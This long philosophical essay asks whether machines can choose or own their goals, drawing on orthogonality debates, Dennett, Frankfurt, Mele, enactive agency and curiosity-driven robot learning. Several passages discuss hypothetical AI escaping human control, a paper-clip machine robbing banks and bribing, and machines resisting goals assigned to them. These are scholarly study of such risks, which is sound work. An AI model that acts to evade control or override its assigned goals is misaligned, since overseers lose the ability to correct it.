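Bruiger responds to McDermott's comparison between chess machines and aeroplanes by saying that birds and planes share a creature's intention to get somewhere as well as aerodynamics, and that in the plane's case the creature is human. Human intentions do explain why planes exist, but an empty plane on autopilot is still flying, even though it isn't going anywhere for its own sake.

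### Choosing goals in one's own life

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg, who studied human intelligence, thought that IQ tests measure analytical ability but miss much of the creative and practical ability that people use outside school. In *Successful Intelligence* (1996) and later work, he described intelligence as an ability to succeed in life by one's own standards and within one's own culture. Later versions of this definition explicitly include forming goals as well as achieving them.

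Suppose a gifted student becomes a lawyer only because her parents want her to, and is miserable. A classmate with a lower IQ finds work that suits him and does it well. Sternberg's theory gives us a reason to say the classmate has been more intelligent about his life, even though the lawyer would outscore him on almost any test.

The theory fits people because they all have lives to run. It is much less clear how to apply it to a language model. A model that never picks a career isn't bad at picking careers, as the lawyer was. As far as anyone knows, it has no life that could go better or worse by its own standards, so perhaps Sternberg's definition doesn't apply to it, rather than giving it a low score.

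One can also reply that Sternberg combines two abilities, solving problems and finding them, and that the lawyer is good only at the first. It may be useful to call both abilities intelligence. But her poor choice of career doesn't show that she is bad at law, and likewise a machine's failure to choose goals wouldn't show that it is bad at reaching them.

The evidence for Sternberg's theory doesn't help much with this question. In the Rainbow Project (2006), he and his colleagues gave American students creative and practical tests, such as writing captions for cartoons and judging how to handle everyday situations. The tests improved predictions of the students' college grades. Other psychologists, notably Linda Gottfredson, have disputed whether practical intelligence is separate from the general ability that IQ tests measure. Either way, the researchers set every task, so students could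 do well without choosing any goals that mattered in their lives.

### Reflecting on a goal

Philosophers studying risk have reached a similar requirement. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument assumes first that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and second that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means something different in each assumption.

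Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need *general intelligence*, meaning intelligence of the human kind at a human level or above, to escape human control. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal. They conclude that the thesis doesn't fit with the assumption that a machine could escape human control, though they say they could be wrong.

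Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can see that bank robbery is relevant to Go can't also see that its goal might be a bad one.

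They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

The general is choosing a subgoal, as the coding agent did, rather than revising a final goal. She gives up the battle because doing so helps to win the war, which is presumably what her government told her to do. The example is still a good description of a skill that soldiers may not need. Müller and Cannon have a better example of revising a final goal in the adult who lets a child win at chess, because the adult really does stop trying to win.

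Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument about risk. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but denies that reflection would normally give it a reason to change that goal. Suppose Bostrom's paper-clip machine considers preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Its goal is still to make paper clips, so it would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which is usually the one it already has.

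Häggström argues that if a machine stopped making paper clips because it concluded that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper standard, then making paper clips was never its final goal. Its final goal must have been something like "make paper clips until you find a worthier goal".

He also answers the complaint about the arbitrary line, arguing that a machine may understand perfectly well the idea that some things matter more than Go and still reject it. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false for this machine that anything matters more than winning.

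Häggström describes one situation in which the paper-clip machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if the machine changes its own goal to preserving ecosystems. The machine agrees because this will result in more paper clips.

His defence works well for a machine with a single final goal that settles every comparison, but people rarely have such a goal. The adult at the chessboard wants to win and also wants the child to have fun, so she can judge one goal by the other without a standard outside all her goals. Müller and Cannon themselves say that we often reflect on goals when they conflict. Häggström suspects that human flexibility about goals reflects confusion more than greater intelligence. He compares the machine's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs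 his old mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison fits instrumental intelligence, but it may also remind readers why they wanted intelligence to include something else.

### Whether understanding can change a goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig had already criticised this kind of defence in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He calls it the "finality argument" because it implies that a rational agent will never change the final goal it starts with. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could in principle come to change its final goal, and he calls such a machine fully autonomous. He does not claim that anyone can build one today.

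One of his arguments is that what a machine takes a goal to mean, and so what it does, depends on how it understands the world. Suppose a machine has turned all the world's paper, and everyone who might have used it, into paper clips. It would have to decide whether the objects it goes on making are still paper clips when there is nothing left to clip. Precise technical language doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A Victorian physicist might have asked a machine to measure the Earth's speed through the aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. On learning that there is no aether, the machine would have to decide whether to give up or work out what the physicist would have wanted.

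Totschnig counts this as the machine determining its own goal, which seems too strong. The machine has a lot of discretion, but if it is working out what the physicist would have wanted, it is still trying to serve the physicist. Similarly, a judge who interprets an old law can change what people have to do without having chosen the law.

His other argument is that a machine with general intelligence would understand that a goal needs support from some value or principle, and so would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He calls this argument incontrovertible. But a machine might understand people's standards for judging goals without adopting them, just as an atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids without feeling obliged to obey it.

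This is an old disagreement. According to Müller and Cannon, Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and are better motivated to act on it, while Hume denied this. A machine that never questioned a terrible goal would be missing some rationality if Kant was right, but might be missing only a desire that most people have if Hume was right. Häggström admits that some questions about his argument remain open if there are objective moral truths.

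Totschnig writes that being ready to reconsider one's final goal seems to be a hallmark of intelligence, but he does not claim to have proved that intelligence requires it. He concedes that his opponents could plausibly reply that it may only be a human peculiarity. Segerdahl (2022), discussing the paper on an ethics blog, asks whether philosophers should be looking for the right human self-image to project onto future AI at all.

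A system could pass this kind of test with a goal someone else gave it. A nurse who thinks hard about what her hospital asks of her and decides it is worth doing has reflected on her goals as much as a nurse who quits. Anyone who follows Müller and Cannon should therefore object to machines that cannot question their goals, whether or not people supplied those goals.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) suggest that working out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could judge the goals people assign to it and decide whether to resist them. The opposing view, which they call the "instrumentality thesis", is that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has.

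They think "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, as "health" is, so any definition includes a judgement about what is valuable. They want people to make that judgement openly, by asking whether they would rather have machines that are completely subservient or machines that help decide which goals are worthwhile. They don't claim to have discovered that the instrumentality thesis is false.

No answer people give would show what present machines can do. The proposal would also be hard to apply. Suppose two machines each refuse an assigned goal, one because it would rather protect a forest and the other because it would rather count grains of sand. The first will probably score higher, but only because the examiners also care about forests. Examiners already rely on their values when they choose tests of coding or mathematics, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply, but two examiners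 who disagree about whether mathematics is worth doing can still agree on whether a proof is correct.

### Having any goal at all

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a complaint similar to Lee's. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that large language models don't have one. Without a goal, he said, a system is only behaving. Patel suggested that the models' goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive and so doesn't change the world.

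But to Sutton, it does not matter who supplies the goal. A chess program has a goal in his sense even if an engineer wrote its reward. He called the reward function "arbitrary". For a chess player the reward is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also like to reward a system for understanding its surroundings better.

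He also explained how such a program can find useful steps toward a distant goal. It learns to predict its chance of winning. If taking a piece raises that prediction, the rise acts as a reward for the move. The engineer specifies only winning as the goal, and the program learns without being told that some captures are worth making.

Sutton also endorsed McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which does not specify where the goals come from. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that they can have the goal of finding a proof and that they are "in some way given that goal". He did not treat being given the goal as a reason to deny that they had it. But Lee would object because people had picked the problem.

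Sutton's remark about prediction is open to question even on his own terms. A weather forecaster can try to be accurate without affecting the weather. In any case, developers also reward today's language models for solving problems, so by his standard these models have a goal at least during that training.

His other objections are stronger. He told Patel that proving theorems is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from experience. He also complained that language models don't keep learning in normal use, so they make no lasting adjustment when something unexpected happens. These are claims about what the models can do, and they might not apply to better machines. He doesn't dismiss the models entirely, either. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview about a company that he and a former student had founded, he said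 that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, says that AI has agency but no intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that people have built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. According to the summary of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, AI systems solve problems and have serious effects on the world "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Public Seminar (2025) introduced a conversation with him by distinguishing solving a puzzle from understanding it.

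Floridi's view is nearly the reverse of that of Chen and colleagues, who argued in Nature that language models have general intelligence but conceded that the models don't form independent goals. The two sides need not disagree much about what the machines do. Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from successful performance, while Floridi thinks success without understanding is not enough. Striano comments in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on how we define intelligence.

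They also mean different things by agency. Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can adapt its rules in the light of experience. None of these criteria requires the system to have chosen a goal. Facal (2026), in the conference report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a wider difficulty in reconciling how AI researchers and philosophers use the word. AI researchers often call something an agent without assuming that it has a point of view or can bear moral responsibility.

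Some of Floridi's critics think he has made agency too easy to achieve. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria but still shouldn't be called agents. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objects to Floridi's claim that "we have liberated agency from intelligence". He argues that ChatGPT doesn't direct its own improvement, because companies constantly monitor and steer it at great expense. He questions the machine's agency because people are behind what it does, which is also Lee's reason for denying its intelligence.

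Floridi's own objection would still apply if companies stopped directing their machines. A machine that picked its own research topic and pursued it for years would be a more impressive agent by his standards, but he could still say that it didn't understand the topic.

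## What makes a goal an agent's own

People, like machines, did not choose their most basic goals. Nobody decides to dislike pain or to want company, and parents, teachers and neighbours influence much of what people later want. If a goal that came from elsewhere can't be an agent's own, humans may have very few goals of their own, and it would be odd to fault machines for the same lack. Daniel Dennett, who was willing to attribute beliefs and desires even to a thermostat, gave the best-known version of this argument.

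### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett published the thought experiment in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than 400 years, and you can't rely on descendants you will never meet. You could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to put a road there. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, moves away from danger and looks for new sources of energy.

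The robot has to make its own plans because you will be unconscious. Other people may have had the same idea, so it must be able to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will work out subgoals from its situation, and some of these may take a century or turn out to be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting you and adopt a different mission.

Dennett's opponents, including the philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor, thought such a robot would have only *derived intentionality*. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The intentionality of a shopping list is derived, since the marks on it are about milk only because people use them that way. On this view, the robot's plans are about energy only because you built it to protect you, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own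 right.

Dennett agreed that the robot's intentionality is derived, but argued that ours is too. Richard Dawkins calls bodies "survival machines" for genes, which can't plan or react quickly themselves. Humans are therefore to their genes what the robot is to the sleeper. If the robot only seems to plan and decide because its purpose is borrowed, the same should be true of us. Daeyeol Lee also treats the brain as an agent of the genes, but he uses the comparison to argue that only living things have intelligence.

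Many philosophers dismissed the argument as too radical. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) wrote that this had surprised him because nobody disputes the biology behind it, though he acknowledged real controversies about how much the biology matters. His critics can accept that evolution shaped human bodies to spread genes and still deny that human goals are borrowed in the way the robot's are.

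### Designers and natural selection

The sleeper had a plan before the robot existed, but genes don't plan and natural selection has no foresight. A critic can therefore say that human goals have causes but that nobody designed them. A mother who feeds her baby isn't carrying out anyone else's wishes, whereas the robot is carrying out the sleeper's.

Dennett knew that selection has no intentions, but he thought it could favour a feature for one effect rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because they thump. Biologists can therefore say what a heart is for without assuming anyone designed it. But this doesn't make the mother's goal someone else's, because genes have "interests" only figuratively.

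The critic has found a real difference, but it is less clear that this difference affects whose goal it is. Many religious people believe that God made them for a purpose, but they don't usually conclude that their love for their children is God's rather than their own. If they lose their faith, they don't conclude that the love has only now become theirs.

Jean-Paul Sartre compared a human made by God to a paper-knife, whose maker decides its purpose before it exists. He held that without God, people have to decide their purposes for themselves. But the purpose a person was made for doesn't determine what she wants. She could know why somebody made her and still want something else, and so could Dennett's robot if another robot persuaded it to abandon its mission.

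In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, the philosopher Bence Nanay (2006) criticised Dennett on different grounds. He argued that a designer's decision explains a thing's function in a way that natural selection doesn't. A corkscrew's function is to open bottles, and a program's function is to do a certain calculation, because somebody designed them to.

Philosophers disagree about whether selection can explain why an individual has a trait. Suppose an animal has two offspring. One has a useful new trait, survives and passes it to her daughter. Her brother lacks the trait and dies. The daughter has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and would have it even if her uncle had lived. Elliott Sober used this kind of reasoning to argue that selection only removes organisms and doesn't give any individual its traits. Karen Neander replied that selection does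 help explain an individual's traits when its effects build up over many generations.

Nanay argues that Dennett's account has another problem even if Neander is right. Dennett has to say that your heart is for pumping because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping, so he needs a reason to count your heart and theirs as the same kind of organ. He can't appeal to their shared function without arguing in a circle, or to their shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent doesn't work either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share a genetic origin but are different kinds of limb. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers cannot think.

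His contrast fits a trained network less well than a program whose author wrote every rule. A developer's intentions can explain what a language model is supposed to do, but they don't fully explain the tendencies that training produces. If the model has goals, they are presumably among those tendencies. Training therefore resembles design because someone wants a certain result, but it also resembles selection because it produces things nobody planned.

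The philosopher Fred Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created, but might acquire it by learning from its own experience. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, and questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. Developers of language models draw something close to such a line when they stop changing the weights. But people also choose what a model learns from, so Dretske's proposal doesn't settle whether the goals it learns are its own.

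### Origin and endorsement

Lee's complaint about problems chosen by humans suggests that a goal is an agent's own only if no one else chose it. Arthur Samuel relied on a similar test when he said that any intentions his draughts program seemed to have were the programmer's.

This origin test is easy to apply to a draughts program but gives strange results for people. Suppose a father makes his daughter practise the violin every day from the age of four, and at thirty she wants nothing more than to play. Her father chose the goal before she did, but it would be strange to tell her that it still isn't hers. If we relaxed the test to allow goals that other people caused but didn't choose, hunger would pass, but the violinist would still fail.

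The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what a person thinks of her own desires. In a 1971 paper, he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to control what he does, so when he gives in, he may feel that a force other than himself has moved him. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully a person's own if she endorses it, wherever it came from, so the violinist's goal is clearly her own.

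The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why the addict's wish to be free of his craving should count as more his own than the craving. Frankfurt later answered that a desire is a person's own if she is wholehearted about it, meaning that she is not divided about what to want and has no wish to change it. This is a good description of someone at peace with her goals, but somebody may have trained her to be at peace with them.

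The same problem arises with language models. A model may write that it is glad to help people because its developer rewarded it for writing that. Approval counts as endorsement only if it affects what the agent does. When the unwilling addict throws his drugs away or asks a friend to lock them up, he shows that he opposes his craving. Similarly, a model would give better evidence that it endorses a goal if it acted to protect that goal when tempted or pressed to do otherwise.

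### Being able to drop a goal

Someone who can't give up a goal, even for a good reason, may seem to be controlled by it. An ordinary thief will usually leave a shop alone if he sees a police officer at the door, but a person with severe kleptomania may steal anyway. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based their account of moral responsibility on this kind of responsiveness to reasons. One could also use it to test ownership, counting a goal as an agent's own if the agent could drop it for a good reason.

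In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write that natural agents revise their goals, while AI systems mostly don't. The goals of AI agents, they write, are still "mostly specified exogenously", as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. The car can form its own subgoals and plans, but animals and people also change their end goals. Chai and Railton explain this by the value of flexibility. Fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar conditions, but they make it harder to adapt when conditions change.

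Chai and Railton don't require an agent to set its own goals. They describe agency by seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. By autonomy they mean operational autonomy, which is using the other six without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle is an agent to a small degree, and so is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A coding agent could score highly on all seven while working only on what its users asked for.

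Chai and Railton think that some independence about goals makes agents safer. Children as young as three or four start to resist adults' requests they see as harmful or unfair. A child or machine that simply obeyed would be dangerous in the hands of a malicious adult. But they also warn that greater autonomy in machines brings its own risks, because machines have not inherited the social feelings that evolution gave humans.

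The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that intelligent machines might revise their goals whether or not we want them to. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines a machine programmed to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. When it discovers that souls don't exist, it has the same problem as Totschnig's machine that was supposed to measure the Earth's speed through the aether. Tegmark adds that people often change their goals as they grow up and learn, and that there is no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence.

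Tegmark also compares a machine's given goal to the one evolution gave humans, which is to pass on our genes. We still use contraceptives because we follow our feelings rather than the genetic goal those feelings evolved to serve. A machine that understood itself might likewise find its programmed goal banal and look for loopholes.

The comparison is useful, but people who use contraception haven't dropped a final goal, because few people ever wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible. They wanted sex, affection and perhaps children, which used to lead to more copies of their genes. Similarly, a trained network might never have had the goal its developers intended, only tendencies that scored well in training. If it later acted against the developers' goal, it might be following those tendencies, just as people using contraceptives follow theirs.

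The revisability test could also exclude some of the goals that people consider most their own. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her son whatever anyone tells her, and she is unlikely to feel that this makes the caring less hers. Frankfurt thought that the things we can't help caring about do more than anything else to make us who we are. A defender of the test could say that she would still listen to reasons about how to care for him, but those reasons concern her subgoals. Being able to drop a goal seems more likely to be good evidence of ownership than a requirement for it.

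### Having something at stake

In a 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose by behaviour alone. Their example was a target-seeking torpedo. It detects how far off course it is and corrects its steering, so it really does pursue the ship. They called such machines intrinsically purposeful. A clock has a purpose in the sense that people make it to tell the time, but its movements don't head toward any final state.

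The philosopher Hans Jonas replied in the 1950s that they had confused having a purpose with serving one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose. If it misses, the navy has lost something but the torpedo is no worse off, and if it hits, it is destroyed. Jonas thought that living things do have purposes of their own, for much the same reason as Bruiger. An organism has to keep taking in material and rebuilding itself, or it dies.

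Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, turned this kind of idea into a set of conditions. They belong to the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the way living things maintain themselves through their activity. On their account, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** It distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity.
- **Normativity.** Some things are good or bad for it, because they help or threaten its continued existence.
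- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its actions, in that it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings instead of merely being pushed around.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and it changes its own movement to get more.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to large language models and concluded that these are not autonomous agents. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, since people supply its hardware and electricity. It is unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network or the computer underneath. The model also has no norms of its own, because engineers wrote the loss function that shaped it and nothing it does puts its existence at risk.

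Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about interactional asymmetry. A bare language model only responds to prompts, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it can influence its own later behaviour. Tools, memory and planning increase this influence. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems are not purely reactive, but still don't consider them genuine agents.

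Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but coding agents now routinely run tests, find failures and fix them. A supporter could reply that a program can detect a failure without being any worse off for it. That seems right, but then the argument rests on the model having nothing at stake, and better error correction won't affect that argument.

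Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a hospital patient whose nurse keeps him alive. She serves his needs, but her care isn't his action. Similarly, when a company keeps a popular language model running, the model isn't maintaining itself. This answers a possible objection, that a language model does have something at stake because companies withdraw models that perform badly.

A machine that earned money and used it to pay for its own electricity and repairs would be harder to dismiss. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three enactive conditions don't mention being alive, so they don't rule out such a machine. Engineers could build one and tell it to keep itself running, and it would then have something at stake in a goal that people had given it.

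Humans also pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker may even die for hers. Barandiaran and Almendros respond that people maintain a network of habits and interests as well as a body. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper, for example, is partly preserving her identity as a philosopher. This makes the account fit human life much better but weakens its link with biological survival. If maintaining a pattern of habits is enough, anyone who excludes machines has to explain why one with a long memory and settled ways of working could never do it.

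### Keeping a goal from one situation to the next

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described a simple sign of purpose, which is keeping the same goal but changing path when something is in the way. If you put a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there. But if there is a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs over it or finds another way round.

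An agent that works around obstacles to reach a goal may not keep that goal in other situations. When a coding agent finds that a library is missing, it can work around the problem and keep trying to pass the tests, much as Romeo gets past a wall to reach Juliet. But in the next conversation, the same model may plan someone's holiday and show no interest in software.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that this longer kind of persistence is part of what makes a person's commitments her own. Plans and policies connect what she does today with what she did last year and will do next month, and so help unify her life. An accountant works on a different client's books every day, but she may bring the same concern for honesty to all of them. We would learn more about her own goals from that concern than from any one assignment.

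If a language model has persistent goals, they are more likely to resemble the honesty the accountant brings to every job than the assignments she is given. Researchers have begun to test whether models show the same preferences when the wording or the task changes.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. His case suggests that a goal can be one's own even if it is stored outside one's head, since he is still hunting his wife's killer for his own reasons. An agent that reads its goals from a file might be like Leonard if it wrote the file itself, but if its user wrote it, the agent would be more like an employee reading a memo.

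Persistence alone can't make a goal an agent's own. A thermostat may keep a house at 20 degrees for thirty years, in all weather, but hardly anyone would call that temperature the thermostat's own goal.

### Manipulated people

It is hard to tell whether a goal's origin matters in itself, because people whose goals have different origins usually differ in other ways too. Philosophers have therefore imagined people who are identical now and differ only in how they got their goals.

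In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has a more relaxed life. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. When Beth wakes up, she is delighted with her values and gets to work.

Beth now endorses her goal as much as Ann does, has as much at stake, could drop it for the same reasons and will probably keep it for as long. But Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to her values, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. Most people would probably agree that the brainwashers did something terrible to Beth.

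This is good evidence that history can matter, but it doesn't support the simple origin test. The problem in Mele's case is that the dean overrode the values Beth already had and her capacity to revise them. A newborn baby has no earlier values for its parents to override, and as far as anyone knows, neither does a network with random weights. Mele's case is more like that of a machine that already had goals before its owners retrained it to pursue different ones. If the machine's first goals were its own, the new ones might not be.

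A child gradually becomes able to question her parents' values while they are still raising her. Some language models also take a limited part in their own training. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revisions. But people wrote the principles, and a model can follow them without judging whether they are good.

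In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life to be selfish and then left him alone. In a third, his family and community trained him rigorously to be selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In every version, his own reasoning leads him to kill. Pereboom sees no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not in the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them.

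Pereboom was asking about blame, and his cases look different if one asks whose goals Plum has. When the neuroscientists intervene at every moment, Plum's selfishness might not persist once they stop, which is a reason to call it theirs. If they programmed him decades ago, the selfishness no longer depends on them. People may feel sorry for Plum and blame the neuroscientists, but the selfishness still seems to be his.

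Mele later devised a case that isolates design more cleanly. A goddess called Diana creates a human zygote because she knows that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and performs the act after thinking it over. We can compare him with an identical man who was conceived in the ordinary way. Mele presents the case as a challenge for people who think that free will is compatible with determinism, but takes no position on whether Ernie is free. Michael McKenna goes further and accepts that the manipulated person in such cases can be responsible if he meets all the usual conditions.

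Diana's plan may well affect how much praise or blame Ernie deserves, but it less plausibly makes his desires hers. He wants to perform the act for his own reasons and knows nothing of hers. Similarly, a father might steer his son toward medicine for the prestige, and the son might become a doctor who wants to cure people.

Even if Mele is right that Beth's new devotion to philosophy is not her own, her papers may be as good as Ann's, and the brainwashing is no reason to think they took less intelligence to write.

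### The tests applied

Four examples show how much the choice of test affects whether a goal counts as an agent's own. The game-playing learner is a program like AlphaZero, and the language-model agent is a 2026 system like the coding agent, with tools and some memory.

| Test | Thermostat | Game-playing learner | Language-model agent | Adult human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin: no one else chose the goal | No | No | **Disputed:** people choose the task, but not every tendency that training produces | **Disputed:** no person chose the basic drives, but other people chose some later goals |
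| Endorsement: the agent wants to have the goal | No | No | **Disputed:** it can express approval, but training may explain this | Usually, though not for an unwilling addict |
| Revisability: the agent can drop the goal for reasons | No | No, it changes its tactics but not what counts as winning | **Disputed:** it can refuse a task, but perhaps only to serve another goal from training | Yes for many goals, **disputed** for the deepest ones |
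| Stakes: the agent's continuation depends on the goal | No | No | No on the enactive account, **disputed** if a setback to its goals is enough | Yes for food and safety, **disputed** for many other goals |
| Persistence: the goal lasts across situations | Only in one narrow job | Only within its games | Yes within a task, **disputed** between conversations | Yes for many goals |

The disagreement comes from Chai and Railton using a weaker idea of stakes than the enactive one. They write that AI agents can have setbacks and gains in pursuing their goals, which act as punishments and rewards when the agents learn. That gives an agent something to lose, but only relative to goals it already has, so having something to lose in this sense can't show that those goals are its own.

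Some of the other disputes are partly about facts. Researchers can test whether a model keeps a preference when the wording changes, or whether it acts on the approval it expresses. Experiments can't settle whether an agent must be able to give up a final goal for that goal to be its own, because the same question arises about the mother who cannot stop loving her son.

A critic who wants a test that clearly excludes present language models but includes people would do best to test for stakes, meaning whether the agent has something to lose by failing. Testing where the goal came from would also cast doubt on whether the violinist's goal is the violinist's own. But a critic who tests for stakes has to give up the complaint that a person chose the machine's goal. A bacterium never chose to need sugar but will die without it, and a machine could invent an entirely new goal and still have nothing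 to lose by failing.

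## How machines can choose goals, and what they have chosen

Engineers have already built machines that choose some of their own goals. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) wrote that ambitions for artificial general intelligence typically include the ability to choose goals autonomously, and asked how a system that learns preassigned tasks could achieve this. One answer is to let the system decide which task to learn next.

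An *autotelic agent* (from the Greek for "self" and "end") is a learning system that generates and selects its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Researchers build such agents largely because choosing what to practise helps a machine learn, much as a pianist improves faster by working on the passages she is just beginning to get right. The agents also let researchers see exactly which choices the machine makes and which people have already made for it.

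### Choosing what to practise

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, described a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The arm can move its gripper to a point, push a cube across the table, lift a cube to a point in the air, or stack one cube on the other. Nobody tells it which of these to do. It learns by repeating a loop:

1. It represents each possible goal as a list of numbers, which give the kind of task and the target position.
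2. It picks a kind of task, and then a target at random.
3. It tries to reach the target.
4. It scores the attempt, with a reward of 0 if the result meets the goal and −1 if it doesn't, and learns from the score.
5. In about a tenth of its attempts it tests itself, and updates its competence at that kind of task, which is the share of recent tests it passed.
6. It picks again, using the new figures.

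The arm can also learn from a miss. If it tried to push the cube to a corner of the table but pushed it to the middle, it can treat the attempt as though the middle had been the target.

The second step is where the arm chooses, and it does so by *learning progress*, the change in its competence. If it passed 3 of its last 10 tests at pushing and 1 of the 10 before that, its progress at pushing is 0.2. The probability of picking goal i is

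p(i) = e/N + (1 − e) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + |LP₂| + … + |LP_N|),

where LP is learning progress, N is the number of goals, and e is the share of picks that the arm makes purely at random. (In the original, the rule picks among kinds of task.)

Suppose e is 0.2 and there are four goals. The success rates here are invented.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress | Probability of picking it |
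| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Push a cube | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Push a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Stack the cubes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Total progress is 0.20, and pushing accounts for three quarters of it, so the probability of picking pushing is 0.2/4 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65. For stacking, it is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25. The other two goals each have only the 0.05 that comes from random picks.

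The arm rarely picks either the goal it has mastered or the impossible one, because its success rate isn't changing at either. The rule works without distinguishing the two. The random picks still matter, because a goal that is too hard today may become possible once the arm has learned something else. The rule uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. If the arm's success rate at reaching fell from 1.00 to 0.85, it would be as likely to pick reaching as pushing.

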